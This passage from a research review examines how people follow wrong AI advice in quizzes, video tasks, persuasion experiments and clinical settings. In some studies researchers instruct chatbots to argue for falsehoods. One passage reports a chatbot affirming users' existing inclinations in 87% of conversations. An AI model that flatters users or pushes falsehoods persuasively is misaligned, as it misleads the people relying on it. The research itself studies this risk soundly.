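| Third (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the fourth experiment, out of every 100 questions, unpaid people without the AI got 28 right, answered "I don't know" to 32 and got 40 wrong. With the AI, they got 11 right, answered "I don't know" to 2 and got 87 wrong. Of the 47 extra wrong answers, about 17 replaced right answers and 30 replaced "I don't know", so the harmful switch rate would miss much of the change.

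Unpaid participants lost nothing by answering wrongly, so it was hardly a mistake for them to write down a plausible answer from the screen instead of "I don't know". The paid groups are better evidence because, under their rules, an answer was worth giving only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. At the rates in the fourth experiment, a paid participant would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

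These people were probably acting on what they believed. In the third experiment, the only one with confidence ratings, paid participants who had the AI rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for those without it. Someone who is 74% sure should answer under these rules. A questionnaire would have detected this false confidence, but it couldn't have shown how many people would bet money on their answers.

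Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would do less to encourage "I don't know" answers when the AI was available, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Payment made people consult the AI slightly less often (in the fourth experiment, 4.5 times in six questions, against 5.3 without payment). It also reduced the share of right answers that people lost because of the AI, from between 61% and 74% to between 41% and 48%. These results may differ from those for the puzzles because the tasks differ. Extra effort can help someone solve a puzzle, but it does little to help them recall a uniform they barely noticed, so paid participants in the film quiz could improve mainly by relying on the AI more selectively. The payments were small, and nobody has tested whether larger ones would do more.

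In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared next to every question without anyone asking for it, much as AI summaries now appear above search results. The effects were as large as before, so they don't depend on people deciding to consult an AI.

The marking may have slightly exaggerated the loss of accuracy. One question asked what vehicle a character drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and the accepted answers included "a car". Someone with no idea could therefore get the mark by guessing "a car", but not by copying the AI's answer, "Fiat 500".

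### When the right answer is a click away

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) gave participants evidence to check the AI's answers against, which people in the film quiz mostly lacked. The 917 participants answered questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each topic came with three YouTube videos that contained the answers. Half the participants had videos of under a minute, and the other half had videos of one to five minutes.

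One group had only the videos. A second group could also question an assistant, based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had processed the same videos. The third group had an assistant that was helpful for the first two topics but gave plausible false answers about the last one.

When people hadn't watched the part of the video with the answer, the assistant's false answers lowered their accuracy by 29 percentage points for short videos and 32 for long ones, to around 20%. When they had watched it, accuracy fell by 9 points for short videos and 5 for long ones. Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

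Comparing only people who watched the relevant part of the video leaves out some of the harm, because the false assistant also drew people away from watching. Without an assistant, people watched the relevant part before about three-quarters of their answers. With the false assistant and long videos, they watched it before only 40%. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the total loss for long videos at around 30 points. Watching might not have protected everyone, since people who choose to watch may be more careful in other ways.

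Some people did become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video for 16% of answers when the assistant was false, compared with 8% when it was helpful. With long videos, the figures were 14% and 10%. The false assistant also no longer saved people time on short videos. The confidence ratings would not have revealed the extra checking or the loss of time savings.

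Møller and colleagues point out that their assistant had already earned people's trust by answering correctly on two topics before it gave false answers. They had no group whose assistant gave false answers from the start, so they couldn't tell how much the earlier correct answers mattered.

### A model that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied how often a chatbot argued for the right answer. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions,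 on half of them or on none. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

The third of their four experiments is the most informative. For each of 420 students, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On that question, the chatbot therefore always argued for a falsehood, and everyone it persuaded gave up a right answer. Half of the students received feedback, which showed them the correct answer after each question. Instead of a conversation, some students saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. The table gives the harmful switch rate on the fifth question.

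| | Chatbot always right before | Chatbot always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students gave up a right answer about as readily for a chatbot that had just been wrong four times as for one that had been right four times (48% and 38%, a difference that could easily be chance). With feedback, they became much warier of the chatbot that had always been wrong. The 21% who still gave up a right answer for it were not reliably more than the few per cent who might have changed their answers anyway.

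Although these students had good reason to listen to the chatbot, their trust was misplaced on the question that counted, where it talked 67% of them out of a correct answer they were almost sure of. Feedback protected students from a chatbot that gave bad advice, but it seems to have left them more exposed to one whose advice was good at first and then turned bad.

When people were unsure of their answers, feedback protected them less. In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was among those they felt least sure about. With feedback, 95% sided with the chatbot that had always been right and 61% with the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. The chatbot was arguing for the truth in about half of the cases, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of such unsure people would have switched by chance, so these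 percentages don't show how often people were misled. But most students who knew the chatbot had been wrong on all four earlier two-choice questions still sided with it on the fifth, even though its record gave them good reason to pick the other answer.

Even without feedback, students were persuaded less often by false arguments than by true ones. In the first four questions of the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet the students who had resisted false arguments were no more sceptical by the fifth question. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. Outside a laboratory, people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and they may never learn whether it was right.

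### Human advisers, and what people said afterwards

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Across all questions, people agreed in the end with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. These figures include true claims and questions on which the participant and adviser agreed from the start. On the final question, the model succeeded 63% of the time when it argued for a false answer, compared with 33% for the human.

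Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to the model identified it as an AI. A good record helped the model far more than it helped human advisers. On the final question, the model persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record, while human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%.

The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them, often on subjects they knew little about. The model's messages were about four times as long as theirs. The comparison shows that a fluent model is more persuasive than a random stranger, but not that people would choose a chatbot over an expert on the subject.

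Jones and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of their advisers. In the first experiment, students followed the always-wrong chatbot on 61% of the final questions, but then rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, where students had no feedback, the always-right and always-wrong chatbots were equally persuasive, but students rated the always-right one as having made false statements less often (3.0 against 4.0 out of 7).

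In both cases, people's ratings reflected the quality of the advice better than their behaviour did, so a survey alone would have suggested that they were wary. But they gave the ratings after their final answers, and in the first experiment after learning whether those answers were right, so some of the distrust may have come too late to affect what they answered. Students were also unsure why the chatbot had been wrong. In the first experiment, they rated two explanations for the always-wrong chatbot almost equally: that it had made honest mistakes (5.7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

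People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject scored better on its questions at first, but they were no harder to persuade.

### Expert players who were rarely misled

The 1.5% comes from a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players competed in teams alongside AI systems (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Take the Wheel*). On one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and decided on a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions. They didn't plant any errors, though they had commissioned questions that would be hard for both people and AI.

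Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer in 1.5% of opportunities, and failed to adopt a right AI answer when their own was wrong in 3.7%. In an earlier version of the paper, with slightly different rates, Gor and colleagues report that teams were right 43% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 82% afterwards.

The 1.5% is not directly comparable with the figures from the other experiments. It appears to be a share of all the times the team was initially right, including times when the AI systems were also right and could not have misled anyone. The rate rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer, which is closer to having a single wrong adviser.

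The measure also leaves out teams that didn't have a right answer to begin with. In about half of all decisions, the players had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had. They then adopted an AI answer 96% of the time, and the AI was right in 73% of these cases. Unsure teams therefore adopted roughly 190 wrong AI answers, compared with about ten cases that counted as overreliance. Most of the 190 probably did the teams little harm, since they had no better answer to give. But when the experts didn't know the answer, they were almost as ready as anyone else to accept one from an AI.

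The AI systems also did harm by agreeing with mistakes. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take the right answer from the other system 61% of the time. Gor and colleagues don't count these cases as overreliance either.

Even the 10% is far below the rates in the other experiments. The players' knowledge is probably one reason, but they also discussed each question, committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and usually had two AI systems to compare. Over the tournament, they also got better at choosing the right system when the two disagreed. The study can't show which of these mattered most.

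### Do rigged errors exaggerate the problem?

All these experiments except the tournament made the AI wrong far more often than it would be in normal use. The film questions are an extreme case, because Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that rarely appear in written text, so a language model would have to guess them. When they tried the questions on newer models in July 2026, including GPT-5.5, the models all got the vehicle question wrong but often got the others right.

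Such results would be badly misleading as an estimate of how much harm chatbots do overall. In the first puzzle experiment, the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever its error rate, it would help them on average as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. A chatbot that was right 95% of the time would raise their accuracy by about 23 points.

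Marcoccia and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure what people do when AI is wrong, not how accurate it is, and that with a mostly accurate AI it would have been hard to tell uncritical reliance from sensible delegation. That is a fair defence of the design, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people behave differently with an AI that is usually right. The other experiments suggest that people would be less careful, since a good record made the chatbot in the feedback groups much more persuasive when it later argued for a falsehood. Experiments rigged to give wrong answers may therefore exaggerate how many errors people meet, while understating how likely they are to miss each one.

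The obscurity of the questions is a weaker objection. People are easiest to mislead about things they don't know, but they also start with fewer right answers to lose. The effect also persists when people know the answer. Combining their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a chatbot would talk 82% of people out of a right answer they were 50% sure of, and 60% out of one they were 90% sure of. The news videos weren't obscure either, and anyone could find the answer by playing them.

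In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw called the puzzle experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use. He also argued that researchers should let people decide whether to consult a working chatbot, because showing them an AI's answer is a different situation. The film experiments give some support for this distinction. Unpaid participants got 11% of questions right when they had to ask for the wrong advice and 7% when it appeared automatically, though the two experiments had different participants.

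The objection applies most to experiments in which the model was instructed to defend a wrong answer. Without feedback, 38% to 48% of students gave up a correct answer they were confident about after a chatbot argued against it, compared with 16% to 19% after a one-line message. The rate for ordinary chatbot errors probably falls between the two, because users can question the chatbot, but it has no instructions to defend its answer and may back down.

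## Do clinicians and patients act on wrong AI advice about health?

Doctors judging cases in their own field know far more about them than most people in the chatbot experiments knew about puzzles or films. That knowledge should make them harder to mislead, and in some experiments it did, but in others specialists did badly when an AI gave them a wrong suggestion.

### Ten right suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

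In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale called BI-RADS. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The Radiological Society of North America explains in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that BI-RADS ratings help doctors decide what to do next but aren't diagnoses.

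The first ten suggestions were all right. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, that the ten correct suggestions were there to make the system credible. In ordinary use, a radiologist would also see many correct suggestions before a wrong one. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes the researchers' worry that radiologists who come to trust an AI may "start mindlessly following" its results. If the errors had come first, the radiologists might have started checking earlier, so the results apply to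 people with some reason to trust the system. We don't know how much the ten correct suggestions mattered, because every radiologist saw them.

After that start, three in ten suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez considers far more than radiologists would see in clinical use. The radiologists therefore had more chances than usual to become suspicious.

The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists also includes the help they got from right suggestions, not just the damage done by wrong ones, because Dratsch and colleagues compared ratings made with right suggestions to ratings made with wrong ones. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would rate half of the images correctly alone, right suggestions would have added 30 points and wrong ones taken away 30.

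Two smaller experiments did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI gave a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers saw nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

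The other experiment tested omission errors, in which the AI fails to flag a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, Sánchez reports, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-movement recordings may explain the fall. Readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI hadn't marked them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the 32-point fall doesn't show how many cancers radiologists miss in practice. But it is better evidence of harm than the larger gap in the BI-RADS experiment, because it is measured against the same readers' performance without AI.

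### A chatbot's diagnoses with errors added

A written AI diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on an image, because the doctor has to reason through much of the case again instead of looking again at one spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

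The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians got these recommendations unchanged. For the others, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

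Physicians with the unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with the altered ones averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages understate the effect of an error, because only half of the altered group's cases included one. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points. If the 30% who didn't consult ChatGPT were also unaffected, the gap was about 40 points among those who did.

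Even so, the comparison was again between right and wrong advice, and no group worked without AI. A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, gives some idea of how much right advice might have helped. Fifty American physicians diagnosed complex written cases either with GPT-4 or with conventional sources only. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If good advice adds so little, the errors probably caused most of the gap in Pakistan. But the cases and physicians were different, and the confidence interval in Goh's trial allowed for a benefit of up to 8 points.

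The Pakistani trial is sometimes useful as a warning against relying on training, but we can't use it to judge whether the course helped because, as Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse.

Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

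### Dermatologists who mostly kept their answers

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found much less reliance. The researchers showed 24 images of skin lesions to 223 dermatologists, who had 15.5 years of experience on average. The dermatologists rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them at the start that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five of the images.

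In 569 cases, a dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The dermatologist's final answer was wrong in 82 of them, a harmful switch rate of 14%. When dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they ended with the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. The AI's advice raised their overall accuracy only slightly, from about 64% to 65%.

Küper and colleagues concluded that the dermatologists could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, because they moved slightly further towards right advice. The difference was tiny, and the counts of changed answers suggest the opposite (14% against 10%). The scoring may explain part of this. An answer counted as right only if it was on the correct side of the scale and outside the middle range of 41 to 60. A dermatologist who marked a benign lesion at 35, saw the AI's wrong mark at 80 and moved to 42 would count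 as having made a harmful switch, despite becoming less sure without adopting the AI's answer. Someone who wrongly marked a malignant lesion at 35 would have to move to at least 61 for the change to count as an improvement.

The dermatologists and radiologists look more alike when we use the same measure for both. From the published counts, the dermatologists' final answers were right in 70% of cases when the AI was right and 44% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the very experienced radiologists. But over half of the dermatologists' gap existed before they saw any advice. Their initial answers were right in 67% of the cases the AI would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong, because the five images the AI got wrong happened to be harder. Some of the radiologists' gap could have the same cause, but we would need their unaided ratings to find out.

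That still leaves the less experienced radiologists, who were right only 20% to 25% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Several differences between the experiments could account for this:

- The dermatologists committed themselves to an answer first, while the radiologists gave their ratings with the AI's help.
- The dermatologists knew that about one answer in five would be wrong. The radiologists' first impression was of a system that was always right.
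- The dermatologists had to choose between benign and malignant, and saw the AI's view as a bare mark on a scale. BI-RADS has more categories, so a wrong suggestion can be close enough to the truth to look reasonable.

Specialist knowledge probably matters too. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners (GPs) judged skin lesions with a fictitious AI. When the AI was wrong, only 10% correctly disagreed with it. Some of the others may have been wrong before they saw its advice, but in the cases where the AI was right, GPs had made the right diagnosis 74% of the time before seeing its advice. GPs who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice. But specialist knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists were specialists too.

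Learning about errors also doesn't guarantee that people will reject the next one. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite feedback after every case. No experiment has varied all these conditions separately, so we don't know which of them protected the dermatologists.

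### What people do, and what they think is wrong with them

Members of the public have less medical knowledge than clinicians to help them judge a chatbot's answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised trial of how well people using a chatbot decide what to do about medical symptoms. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to respond as if they were at home with those symptoms. Participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

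Participants chose the health service they needed from five options, which ranged from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They also said which medical conditions had led them to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The chatbots made no detectable difference to the choice of action. About 43% of choices were right overall, and no chatbot group exceeded 44.2%. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. They did so in no more than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds were 1.76 times as high.

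A university press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), summarised this by calling chatbots "less helpful than search engines". That is fair for naming the condition but not for choosing what to do. The choice matters more to the patient, who may mistake a blood clot in the lung for pneumonia and still go to hospital in time, or may suspect the clot and wait too long.

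Even with an average difference of zero, some people could have come to harm. A chatbot could send some people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, but keep just as many at home who should have gone. In the most alarming pair of conversations, two users sent similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

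### Wrong advice or a failed conversation?

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants then included a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their final answers.

The models could identify about 95 of every 100 cases, but they mentioned a relevant condition in only about 70 of every 100 conversations with participants. Much of this gap seems to come from what participants told them. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information, though in seven of those the user added symptoms later. Other users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

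The second loss, from about 70 cases to 34 or fewer, happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right conditions from the chatbot's list, relying too little on its correct suggestions and too much on its wrong ones.

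Some errors clearly came from the models. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a right answer and added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended both an incomplete American telephone number and Australia's emergency number. Some participants noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them.

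The models' limits mattered more for the choice of action. Even with the full scenario, they recommended the right action in only 56.3% of cases, ranging from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o. A person who described every symptom and followed the advice would still have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten.

Blame can't always be assigned to the user or the model alone. If a user leaves out a crucial symptom and the model gives a confident wrong answer, the user's message was incomplete, but a good doctor would have asked about it. Bean and colleagues make the same comparison with doctors, who interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

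The trial can't show how often people follow wrong advice, because the researchers planted no errors and didn't script the conversations. It estimates the overall effect of giving people a chatbot, including the good advice they ignored. The models it tested date from 2024. Newer ones know more medicine, but Bean and colleagues doubt that this alone will help users, since the tested models already did much better by themselves than with people. The researchers also couldn't predict users' performance by having another language model play the patient. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants.

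People can often recognise bad medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, members of the public judged accurate and inaccurate chatbot answers about symptoms, and trusted the inaccurate ones less. But their willingness to follow the advice did not always match their view of the chatbot, and disclaimers did not reliably make them say they would seek a second opinion. The study recorded only what people said they would do.

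### From simulated cases to patients

None of the results so far involves treatment given to a patient. No woman had a biopsy because of a radiologist's rating in the mammogram experiment, and participants in the Oxford trial "called an ambulance" by choosing an option on a screen. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that written scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of having life-threatening symptoms. Steering experiments with fictitious supplements are similarly limited because participants can't take the supplements.

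Some researchers have come closer to observing real care by measuring treatment decisions, although the patients in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* were simulated. An AI wrongly classified some of them as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug to be more effective for them, so the error affected both the treatment and what the physicians learned from it.

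Treating real patients could make doctors either more or less likely to act on an AI error. They have more reason to check when a patient could die, and they can order another test or see the patient again. But they may also be tired, short of time and using a system that is nearly always right.

Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, studied software errors in ordinary care in Sweden. The software interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and is much older than today's language models. Experts re-examined recordings from the first half of 2016 in which the software had reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, both abnormal heart rhythms. In a conference abstract on the study, Thulesius, Lindow and colleagues reported that 89 of 988 such readings, or 9%,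 were wrong. Doctors had failed to correct 36 of the 89.

Doctors left 40% of the software's wrong readings uncorrected. The patients were real, none of the errors were planted, and the software was right 91% of the time, which suggests that doctors also rely on wrong output outside artificial experiments. But some of the 36 doctors might have misread the recording without the computer, so the figure is closer to a follow rate than to a measure of harm. Such errors could have serious consequences, because doctors often treat these rhythms with drugs that prevent blood clots but increase the risk of bleeding.

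Larger trials in real care have measured whether AI helps overall. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, described by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI missed them, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds with AI than without. The rate was lower, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. Individual radiologists may still have missed cancers because of the AI, but if so, the additional cancers it helped them find offset those misses.

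A randomised trial in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics tested a language model that advised clinicians during ordinary visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same clinic network, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The trial also found better decisions, but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. ReachMD, a medical education site, reported that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

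Wrong advice could have caused harm that those averages don't show. Suppose the model gave wrong advice in 5% of visits, clinicians followed it half of the time, and this made treatment fail in one in ten of those cases. The failure rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points, or 25 patients in every 10,000. Good advice could prevent as many failures and leave the total unchanged. Even if it didn't, the trial's 9,691 patients would probably have been too few to detect the harm. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reported that detecting a modest improvement in outcomes in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

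## Does what people say about AI predict whether they check it and follow it?

Some survey answers predict what people do with wrong AI advice, but the usual questions, about trust in AI or preference for a human, are often poor predictors of whether someone will accept a particular wrong answer. If they predicted this well, researchers could find out who is at risk with a questionnaire, which costs far less than a trial with 100,000 patients.

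### Preferring one adviser and following another

In *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools*, Revell (2026) reported from a Gallup study that only 18% of Americans use AI tools for financial guidance and that most trust human advisers more for major decisions. People who prefer a human adviser may still follow an AI's advice once they see it, so these figures don't establish that AI advice would have little influence on people who don't currently use it.

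In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso (2024) tested whether people follow the adviser they say they prefer, in two experiments with 716 people. In each round of an investment game, participants chose how much to invest, saw advice from an AI or a human, and chose again. Their results affected their pay. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), their average preference in the first experiment was 57. On average, they moved 43% of the way towards the advice, and about as far for the AI as for the human. Only people with strong preferences followed their favoured source more. In a poster on the same experiments, Musso and Kappes report that the second, with 578 people, repeated all the results of the first.

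An average of 57 is close to indifference, so most people had little preference to override. The question also asked them to compare two advisers, but each person had only one. Someone who ranks a human above an AI may still think the AI's advice is better than their own guess, which is the comparison that matters when the AI is their only adviser. People's stated intention to take advice from a source, which is closer to the decision, predicted how far they followed it better than their preference did.

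*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite preference, but again little sign of it in behaviour. About 420 people decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and they knew the researchers would carry out their decision if they won. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. A typical trust rating for the chatbot was higher than about four in five of the ratings for humans. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after a conversation with the chatbot, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

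That doesn't prove the chatbot had no effect. Based on the published figures, it could have lowered the average donation by as much as £10 or raised it by about £1. More importantly, the chatbot rarely suggested that people do anything different. It affirmed what they were inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the humans' £35.90. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times.

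People seem to have liked an adviser that went along with them, and such an adviser has little influence on them, however much they trust it. The experiment therefore shows that high ratings are a poor sign of influence, but not what people would do if a trusted chatbot urged them towards a mistake. Ratings may also be a poor way to detect manipulation, because people thought an adviser was less manipulative the more they felt it had agreed with them.

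### Lower trust in wrong advice, and half of it accepted

In the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, 68 participants, 59 of them nurses, each judged 21 written cases. The AI's recommendation was right in 10 cases and wrong in 11, and participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. They also rated each recommendation from 1 to 7 on how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The average of these three answers was the trust score. Wrong recommendations scored about 0.8 points lower than right ones, although participants gave their ratings before learning which were wrong.

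Participants accepted 84% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, and their trust was also lower for the wrong ones. For the easier cases, the researchers' statistical model estimates average trust at about 4.8 for right recommendations and 4.0, the middle of the scale, for wrong ones. The ratings and the decisions therefore agree fairly well, and they don't clearly show people accepting advice they distrusted.

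Averages can't show whether trust predicted each decision. Suppose a wrong recommendation gets an average rating of 4, and half of the participants accept it. The ratings would predict every decision if the half who accepted it rated it 6 and the other half rated it 2. But all of the participants may have rated it 4 and then decided more or less at random. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the link within individuals. The test would be worth doing because the ratings varied widely (27% were 6 or higher and 18% were 2 or lower). Its result could still mislead, because participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and then rated it on the same screen, so some may have picked a rating to match their decision.

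Participants who said before the first case that they wanted to use AI in their work later gave individual recommendations higher ratings. General trust in AI, also reported beforehand, had no clear additional effect, perhaps because people who trust AI also tend to want to use it.

### When an AI gets worse and then recovers

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, measured trust repeatedly while they changed the quality of the advice. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images into two categories. Some sorted geometric shapes, and others real and fake pictures. They did this once alone and again on a later day with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and finally 90% again. Participants rated their trust, distrust and use of the advice five times.

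In Peters and Scharlau's study, people became worse at telling the categories apart while the advice was bad, then returned to their earlier level when it improved. That level was about twice what they had achieved alone (a d′ of 2.0 compared with 0.95), so they must have gone back to using the advice or never stopped. Yet their trust fell during the bad phase and stayed low.

But their abstract states that trust rose, and the positive coefficient in their table also seems to fit a rise better than a fall. They explain the fall in some detail in the results and discussion, so trust probably fell, but someone should check the public data. Either way, the trust ratings shifted and stayed there, while performance returned to normal. Participants' reports of how much they used the advice also returned to their initial level, so that question tracked behaviour better than the one about trust.

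Participants who reported more trust did accept more advice (a correlation of 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between people). They also gained more when the advice was right and lost more when it was wrong. Trust seems to go with readiness to accept advice rather than skill at telling right advice from wrong. But participants rated their trust during the task, so accepting the advice may have made them trust it more.

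Peters and Scharlau also tried to change people's attitude directly. They told everyone that the AI was good but made some errors. They also told one group that these errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The table gives the rates published in *Interacting with fallible AI*. "Switched" means that people took the AI's answer after giving a different one on their own.

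| | Told to be sceptical | Not told to be sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Accepted right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Switched to right advice | 74.4% | 74.1% |

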